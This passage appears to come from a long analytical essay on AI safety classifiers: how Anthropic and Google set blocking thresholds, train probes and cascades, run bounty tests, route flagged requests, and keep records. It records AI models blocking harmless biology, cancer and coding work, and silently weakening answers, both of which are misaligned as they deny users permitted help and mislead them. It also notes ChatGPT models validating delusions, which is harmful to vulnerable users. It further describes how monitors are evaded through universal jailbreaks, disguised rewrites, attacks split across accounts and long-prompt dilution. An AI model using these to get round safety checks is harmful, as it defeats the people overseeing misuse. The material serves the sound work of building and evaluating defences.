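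A more dangerous model therefore justifies a wider margin even if its users stay the same. So does anything that makes a wrongful block less harmful, such as passing the request to an older model instead of refusing it. Nobody can reliably estimate *H* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the formula is more useful for showing which way to move the threshold than for setting it.

Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch, which could mean up to 50,000 in a million. Unless attackers were far more common than in the example, nearly all of those sessions were harmless. But Anthropic would count fewer false positives, because it includes only uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under its policy, blocking a penetration tester's request is a correct result, even if the tester has a signed contract and is doing nothing wrong. The false positive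 rate can therefore fall without the model becoming more useful to penetration testers.

Outsiders can estimate the classifier's false-positive rate by sending the model questions known to be harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a test that used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark, with Opus 4.8 as the control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model, so a measured rate may not hold later. Exam questions also poorly represent what customers ask, and each customer's rate depends on their work.

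### Biology, where nearly everything was off limits at first

Anthropic graded cybersecurity requests but launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and worked out the exceptions afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere.

thezvi quotes an exercise from Anthropic's system card that helps to explain the worry. Two-person teams of biologists worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that their plans and protocols would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. With only six teams and no laboratory work, the exercise is weak evidence of what a malicious group could actually build, but the result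 points in a worrying direction.

Harmful and legitimate biology also overlap at the most dangerous steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this overlap by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

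Also, the main argument for leniency in cybersecurity doesn't apply to biology. A defender who learns of a flaw can usually patch it, but knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't give anyone a comparably quick remedy.

Blocking nearly all biology requests is practical for a developer short of time. The classifier only has to recognise that a request concerns biology, which is much easier than judging whether a particular experiment is suspicious, and attackers have fewer exceptions to exploit. But it also blocks requests from students, patients and doctors.

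On 7 August 2026, about two months after the launch, Anthropic announced a narrower boundary. Before retraining the classifier, it had consulted experts and rewritten the rules the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail. In its tests, the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits, so the model was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

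The 85 percent is an average over everyone who asks about biology. The problem may have disappeared for a patient with a question about a blood test and barely changed for a virologist.

### The argument over blocked harmless work

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a Business Insider story, shows Claude switching to the weaker model when asked basic questions about cancer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative". thezvi calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, and found that Fable 5 would not discuss its own system card.

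Programmers had a similar complaint about the cybersecurity safeguards. In Anthropic's published results for the next version, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This is unusually clean evidence of how much overblocking lowers performance, because the safeguards are the only difference between the two products.

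Security professionals worried about falling behind attackers. In *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All* (Poireault, 2026), Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 urged Anthropic to keep giving vetted defenders access to Mythos-class models. Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, doubted that the restrictions would stop attackers at all, because he expected them to go "straight after the capability itself". If Rubin is right, a wide margin mostly hurts honest users. But attackers would need another source for the capability, and according to Anthropic, no other model matched Mythos 5 at the time.

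Anthropic replies that the wide margin allowed an earlier release, and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for the many people who never ask about biology or security. thezvi makes the same point more sharply, arguing that a user who objects to getting Opus 4.8 in 5 percent of sessions should compare that with getting it in all of them, because Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos.

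Anthropic took two months to redraw the biology boundary, which suggests that its estimate of the delay was honest. Even biologists were no worse off than under a delay, since they could still use the older model for their biology questions. But releasing the model sooner justifies a wide margin only at launch. After that, Anthropic has to justify each blocked request by the harm it might prevent. thezvi also accepts this, and wants the company to cut the 5 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent.

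### What Fable 5.1 changed

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), the September version responded to customers' feedback on safeguards, price and data retention. The main change in cybersecurity is that Fable 5.1 lets any user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable files that a software company ships to its customers.

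Anthropic reasons that people who defend a program usually have its source code, while attackers often don't. The company admits that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. A hospital that relies on old equipment from a defunct manufacturer might need to, for example. The rule is also imperfect in the other direction, because attackers can read the source code of open-source software.

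The new rule is easier to apply than July's because a classifier can usually detect from the conversation whether the user has supplied source code. July's rule depended on whether other models could find the same flaw, which nobody can know until someone has found the flaw and tested the other models on it. Anthropic's capability tests also supported the change. They showed that Mythos 5.1's advantage over Opus 5 lay mainly in exploiting flaws, so allowing more searching for flaws gave attackers little that they couldn't get from Opus 5.

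Anthropic ran three checks on the new boundary. The first measured recall on examples from the prohibited and high-risk categories. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the test's scale, which is reassuring, but a saturated test can't show whether one version is better than another. The test also measures coverage of known kinds of request rather than resistance to a determined attacker.

The second check used real requests to find vulnerabilities that another AI model had graded. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5, and about as many as Opus 5 did at its launch. For the third, Anthropic took a general mixture of cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model. But Sonnet 5 also failed to catch some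 of the forbidden searches in compiled programs.

These comparisons are good evidence that the safeguards became less intrusive, since every model received the same requests. They are weaker evidence of how often a customer would be blocked, because the sessions in the third check came from users of older models, who may have made easier requests. A model also did the grading according to Anthropic's own policy, so work that the policy misclassifies would not be counted as a mistake.

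Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but still reduced the number of false positives. A developer can keep a cautious threshold and block fewer people by changing the written rules so that some requests are no longer restricted, and by using a better classifier to separate the rest more accurately. Cybersecurity remained harder. In September, Anthropic reported on its help pages that false positive rates were lowest for the classifiers covering biology, frontier model development and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a rival.

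### Whether Fable 5.2 moved the line again

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. If those two subjects accounted for almost all blocks, cybersecurity made up roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1.

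Fable 5.2 keeps the main restrictions, still blocking penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the improvement came in the margin, where the classifiers now wrongly block fewer harmless requests. A drop in the number of blocks doesn't confirm this, because the number would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the classifiers' recall or trying to break the safeguards.

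Meanwhile, the model became better at finding flaws. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security company told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Under the July policy, searches for those bugs would have counted as high-risk dual use. The argument that an open search of source code adds little to what attackers already have was therefore weaker in November than in September. The case for allowing such searches now depends more on defenders finding the flaws first and fixing them in time.

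## Detecting restricted cases while the model runs

A written policy can't block anything until a detector can apply it to live traffic. The detector has to classify each exchange before the user receives the harmful part of an answer. It also has to use little compute, because it runs on every exchange and nearly all of them are harmless.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the method on which Anthropic still models its classifiers. It starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifier should block and allow. One constitution, for chemical weapons, forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals but allows listing common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. The method then turns these rules into training data and uses the data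 to train the classifier.

1. Write questions. A language model without safety training writes many questions for each rule, on both sides of the boundary.
2. Write answers. The same model produces harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Vary the examples. Software translates them, paraphrases them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
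4. Add new attacks. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further ones.
5. Train the classifier. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.
6. Set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On a public collection of real multi-turn chats, for instance, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points.

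The allowed examples in a classifier's training data are as important as the forbidden ones. If every chemistry question in the data were harmful, the classifier could score well by flagging all chemistry. Fable 5's narrower biology boundary of August 2026 depended on allowed examples.

The developer can also move the boundary fairly easily by editing the written rules, generating new examples and retraining the classifier. But a model generates most of the examples, and they may not cover what real attackers try. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers generally became more robust with more training data, more kinds of variation and a larger underlying model.

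### The first version and its price

The first system used two classifiers. One read the user's prompt, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer. This let users read the answer as it appeared instead of waiting for a check at the end.

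In a bug bounty programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an early prototype, answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. None of their reports showed the model answering all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable.

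An improved version, trained to block chemical weapons information, was much more practical. It stopped over 95 percent of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, while Claude's own training stopped 14 percent. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, an increase that was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the model's computing cost, a considerable expense for a company that serves millions of people.

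Some participants defeated the safeguard in a public test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, describes a week-long demonstration in February 2025 in which 339 people attacked a guarded model. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days. One of the four used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The participants had help that a real attacker would lack, including an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched them in normal operation.

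### Seeing both sides of an exchange

A classifier that reads only the answer can miss what the answer is about. "Heat it gently, then filter it" could come from a recipe for stock or instructions for making a poison, depending on the question. Checking the question separately doesn't solve this, because a question can also look harmless until the answer makes its meaning clear. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this weakness of using separate classifiers for the question and the answer.

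Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which processes the prompt first and then checks the answer in small batches with the prompt still in context. It needed no new training method, because they took their existing prompt classifier and kept running it through the answer.

The researchers compared the systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, defined as techniques that get more than five of eight forbidden CBRN questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced only about four, so the count of two could partly be luck. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Testers found four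 against the older system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours of work, and only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the older pair, because a larger model now processed the answers as well.

### Reading the model's activations

Most of that expense comes from running a second language model over text that the main model has already processed. A probe avoids it by reusing the main model's work. As a language model handles each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations, which the model uses to choose the next token and then discards. These numbers carry information about the meaning of the text, including whether it concerns something dangerous. (Researchers also use probes to look for deceptive intentions in a model, which is a separate use.)

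A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

It then converts the score *z* into a probability of harm:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent, and a score of −4 gives about 2 percent. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

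Probes take very little computation. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, probing every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can make a raw probe produce a very high score, however, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose one token scores 10 and the 15 around it each score −2. A score of 10 alone would imply a probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average of all 16 is −1.25, which implies about 22 percent. In live use, they replace this average with an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number and updating it with each new score.

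Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 percent estimate throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error by e raised to the power of its smoothed score, so the tokens with the highest scores dominate the loss. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. That matches live use, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

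In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe beat a small external classifier and nearly matched one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining two external classifiers. This seems to be because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their rankings of the attacks agreed less than those of the two external classifiers did, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

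According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, but Google DeepMind's experience with probes suggests that the advantage has limits.

### What a cascade saves

The final system is a cascade. The probe reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the probe's flag leads only to a second check, it can afford many false alarms that users never notice. The system then combines the two scores:

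final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With an illustrative threshold of zero, the exchange would go through. A clearly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score, but a high probe score still raises the final score when the classifier score is negative.

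The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = *c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *s* is the share of exchanges it escalates, and *c*₂ is the cost of the second stage. The probe's cost is close to zero, and it escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 0.055 × *c*₂, which is 18 times less than running the second stage on everything.

Cunningham and colleagues report a saving of about 40-fold compared with their first exchange classifier, so another factor of a little over two has to come from somewhere else. It comes from a cheaper second stage, as the figures for an intermediate design show. On a scale where the older pair of classifiers costs 100, the first exchange classifier costs 150. The intermediate design, a cascade of two language models, costs 27.8. Its first stage accounts for about 77 percent of that, which leaves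 6.4 for the second stage. Since the second stage read about 10 percent of traffic, running it on everything would have cost about 64. The final system also uses a second stage built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.5 percent of 64 is 3.5, which is the reported cost. Newer base models and a more efficient way of running them had thus cut the cost of the full classifier from 150 to about 64. (Cunningham and colleagues put this part of the saving at threefold, somewhat more than their own figures imply.)

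| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A probe is so useful as the first stage because the system incurs that stage's cost even when it escalates nothing. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage alone cost about 21, six times as much as the whole final system. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

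The refusal rate of 0.05 percent comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. The system ran in shadow mode, recording what it would have blocked without blocking it. Anthropic describes the result as an 87 percent drop from the first system's 0.38 percent. The drop is only about a third when measured against the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own tests, and two of the other designs refused slightly less than the final system. The final system's main advantage is therefore that it uses less compute.

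The rate is far below Fable 5's at launch, which was up to 5 percent of sessions. This is probably because this system looked only for CBRN weapons content, while Fable 5 restricted much more. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many queries.

### What 1,700 hours of attacks did not achieve

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as a technique that got all eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours of work, they found one high-risk vulnerability, a technique that got answers to at least six of the eight questions.

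This is good evidence that breaking the system takes skill and time, but weaker evidence that the system is more robust than the cascade of two language models. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the cascade's rate they would have found one or two.

The bounty programme may also underestimate the best attackers. Its participants never fully broke the cascade of two language models either, meaning they never got it to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A similar group might well succeed against the final system.

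### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In the same month, Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes trained to recognise requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes checked only the user's input.

Their main finding is about prompt length. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of harmless code. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99.13 percent of these attacks.

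Averaging scores across tokens can hide a short harmful request in a long input. Suppose a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token. On its own it averages 10, which would clearly raise an alarm. Among 900,000 tokens of code that score −2 each, it barely changes the average, which stays at about −2. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, had much the same problem and missed 87.88 percent.

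Using the highest token score instead of the average avoids the dilution but causes false alarms on long prompts. If a harmless token has a one in a million chance of scoring high enough to trigger the probe, a 100-token prompt will almost never trigger it, but a 900,000-token prompt will about 59 percent of the time. One probe built on the highest-scoring single tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14 percent of harmless long prompts.

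Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so that a short harmful passage stands out but a single odd token usually doesn't.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
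| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Probe on highest single tokens | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. The activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory that the engineers had to keep moving data in and out of the processors.

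The moving average in Anthropic's probe can react to a short harmful passage anywhere in a conversation, so dilution should be less of a problem, but false alarms could be a problem. Kramár and colleagues tested an earlier kind of moving-average probe from Anthropic and found that it flagged 13.55 percent of harmless long prompts. Anthropic trained the newer probe with smoothing in place, which should help, and its low refusal rate on real traffic is reassuring. But the comparison used 7,000 attack exchanges cut off at 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the probe still catches attacks in prompts fifty times as long.

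DeepMind's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is low, flags it immediately if the score is high, and sends it to a language model only if the score is in between. When it sent about 8 percent of requests to the language model, it made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. By the cost formula, this cost about a twelfth as much as sending every request to the language model. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Flash alone.

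Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by giving a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. The selected probe therefore flagged only 0.7 percent of routine requests from programmers, compared with 6.71 percent of harmless security questions.

Deliberate disguise remained a serious problem. The selected probe missed 42.46 percent of attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, and 26.25 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better but still missed 20.65 and 13.51 percent, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Reading activations evidently doesn't make a detector very hard to fool, at least for this subject and these probes.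 Google nevertheless uses probes informed by this work in its public Gemini products, where a detector that needs little compute and catches most undisguised attacks is still useful.

### The two stages in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard follows the same general plan. According to Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic and sends whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier. The classifier decides whether to block the exchange, taking the probe's result into account.

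The first stage therefore mainly identifies the subject of an exchange and leaves the detection of harm to the second stage, whereas the probe in the January system looked for harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's biology safeguards also begin with a topic filter. As with Fable 5's first biology boundary, the topic is easier to recognise than harm, but the filter also sends every harmless request about that topic to the second stage. If a tenth of a service's traffic concerned cybersecurity, the cascade would reduce computation by at most a factor of ten, and it would save almost none on a service used mainly by security engineers.

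To train the classifier, Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its rules and rewrote them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added new attacks written by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. An agent that works through a network for hours can do most of the attack itself, while a single answer about a known flaw helps an attacker only a little.

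### Harm spread over many exchanges

All of these detectors judge one exchange or one conversation at a time, so they cannot recognise harm that arises only when several are combined. Someone might ask for one part of a harmful program and then, days later and from another account, ask for the rest, and the policy might allow each request. When an outside company tested Fable 5.1, its testers obtained material for attacks in ten sessions through requests that were individually allowed. Only four of those sessions led to a working exploit, and all four needed the help of a weaker model.

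A stricter threshold would not solve this, because it would also block the same ordinary requests from everyone else.

Records of past use can reveal some of these patterns. Suppose a probe escalates 5.5 percent of a typical customer's exchanges, and the classifier then clears nearly all of them. A typical customer with 200 exchanges would have about 11 escalations. A customer with 90 escalations over the same number of exchanges would stand out, even if the system had never blocked anything. That customer could be testing the edge of the boundary, or could be a security engineer doing a normal week's work. The high count is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to read the conversations or find out who the customer is.

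Developers can do this kind of analysis offline, after the exchange is over. Because no user is waiting for a reply, they can use slower and more capable models, compare many conversations and ask a person to review the doubtful ones. Anthropic uses offline monitoring alongside its classifiers. When analysts find a disguise that a classifier missed, they can add it to the classifier's training data.

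Offline analysis can stop a campaign that takes weeks, for instance by closing the account, but it comes too late for the most dangerous requests, which still need to be blocked in real time.

### The 30-day rule

Offline analysis requires stored prompts and answers, but many businesses had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic kept neither. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days of retention for all traffic to models of this class, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. According to Amazon's launch announcement, as quoted on Hacker News, the purpose was to detect patterns of misuse "not visible from a single exchange". Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

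The rule made little difference to individuals. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, so the change affected only organisations with zero retention.

Those organisations had good reason to object. Nearly all the people whose data Anthropic would keep had done nothing suspicious. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the requirement overrode agreements companies had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A company that used Fable through Amazon also had to let its data leave Amazon's security boundary, which can conflict with a hospital's or bank's legal duties. A store of recent prompts from many companies, full of source code and business plans, is also attractive to thieves.

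Anthropic's case for the rule is strongest where the harm would be greatest and would build up slowly, because a classifier alone would then leave a significant gap. The case is weaker for large, known businesses, because Anthropic can identify them and they have contracts and often their own security teams. But someone who steals an employee's login can exploit the trust given to the company, so even known customers pose some risk.

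Anthropic backed down from the rule in September, less than three months after introducing it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a response to customers' complaints and as meant to offer the same privacy as zero retention. The replacement keeps the records on the customer's servers or with a cloud provider instead of with Anthropic. Until it was ready, eligible companies could use Fable without retention. Anthropic says the new terms also apply to Fable 5.2.

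OpenAI had announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, the month before. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes it as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

Both approaches suggest that privacy and offline analysis can be partly combined. If records stay with the customer, someone can still investigate a suspicious account within one company, but patterns across companies are probably harder to see. An attacker who divided the work evenly among stolen accounts at five companies would leave only a fifth of the evidence at each, which might be too little for any of them to notice.

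## What happens after a request is flagged

Nearly all flagged requests come from harmless users, so the system's response to a flag largely determines how much a safeguard hinders them. The system can refuse, send the request to a weaker model or a more careful one, or weaken the answer without telling anyone. It can also let the request through if the user belongs to a vetted group.

| Response | Protection | Cost to a harmless user | Does the user know? |
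|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The flagged request gets no help | No answer, and perhaps an unfinished task | Yes |
| Hand over to a weaker model | An attacker gets only what the weaker model can do | A weaker answer | Yes, if the system shows a notice |
| Hand over to a more careful model | Protects vulnerable users more than it stops attackers | A change of tone, perhaps a slower reply | In ChatGPT, when they ask |
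| Limit the model silently | Attackers find the boundary hard to test | A worse answer that looks like an ordinary one | No |
| Lift the limit for vetted users | As good as the vetting | An application and a wait | Yes |

### Refusing, or handing over to a weaker model

A refusal denies help to harmless users as well as attackers. A chat user can rephrase the question or try another product. A hard block is more disruptive when a coding agent has been working for three hours, because it ends the conversation and may leave the job half done.

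Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When they flagged a request, it went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic said at launch that this was a far better experience than an outright refusal.

Anthropic's classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity work in general, not just exploit writing, because Mythos-class models can also carry out the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. Anthropic sent the flagged requests to Opus 4.8.

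Anthropic made the biology and chemistry classifiers so broad because it was no longer certain that its earlier ones, which blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, were enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. That virus is used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

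Distillation was on the list because a rival that copied Fable's abilities could release the copy without safeguards. Fallback only partly solves this problem, since the rival still collects answers from Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 told users whenever it fell back, and in sessions without a fallback it performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

The safety of handing over a flagged request depends on the model that receives it. Opus 4.8 was already on general release, so an attacker whom the classifier catches gets help that was already available. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Fable 5.1 in September, when it concluded from the two models' nearly identical hacking scores that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8.

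By the time Anthropic tested the complete system, it sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged requests about biology or AI development to the newer Opus 5. Opus 5's results in the Firefox test gave Anthropic a good reason to keep cybersecurity requests away from it. A developer can't use this design without an older model that is both useful and safe enough.

Even an announced fallback can confuse users. When Fable 5 returned in July after its suspension, many insisted that Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company took a day to establish that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

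### Handing over to a more careful model

A weaker model makes sense when the user might be dangerous, but in 2025 OpenAI had to deal with conversations in which the user was often the person at risk. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reports that some ChatGPT models had validated users' delusions instead of steering the conversation somewhere safer. A teenage boy had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI was facing a wrongful death lawsuit.

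OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Refusing would be a poor response to someone in distress, and a less capable model might handle the conversation worse. The router therefore selects a model that will respond with more care, regardless of its other abilities.

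Testing began in late September, and users noticed before OpenAI explained it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), written by a ChatGPT user, dates the discovery to 27 September. It found that the system was redirecting prompts meant for GPT-5 to an undocumented model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety".

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

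Users objected to the secrecy and scope of the switching. People who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask about one. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the router as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category than sensitive or emotional topics. Someone grieving for a parent, for example, is having an emotional conversation but may not be in danger. They may also have chosen a model for its tone, and would now get replies in two different tones within one chat.

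The objection to secrecy seems right to me-too small a matter to justify hiding: a one-line notice would have cost OpenAI little.

According to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), OpenAI soon changed this routing so that, from October, sensitive conversations that start on a non-reasoning model go to GPT-5 Instant, which gives helpful answers more quickly. Mental health experts guided updates that help ChatGPT calm a conversation and point people to crisis services. The change suggests that a model can respond carefully without reasoning at length first, if the developer has prepared it for such conversations.

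### Limiting the model without telling the user

The safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models at first weakened answers silently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's description of it. The safeguard covered work such as building training systems for large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the company argued that a technical limit would avoid helping those most willing to break them.

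jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the original card, lists three ways of weakening an answer. Anthropic could alter the prompt, add a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction), or switch on a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose. All three leave the main model's own weights as they were.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Together, these figures imply a heavy effect on a few customers. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken responses to at least 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the share would still be at least 3 percent.

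mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, makes the strongest case against the design. A user who meets a mistaken refusal can see it and work around it. A user who gets a deliberately weakened answer can't distinguish it from a hard problem or a badly written prompt. Suppose a university researcher asks why a training run keeps failing and gets poor advice. The researcher might spend a week checking the data before suspecting the model. mkotlikov also observes that the 0.03 percent counts how often the safeguard fires, which says nothing about how often it fires on the wrong person.

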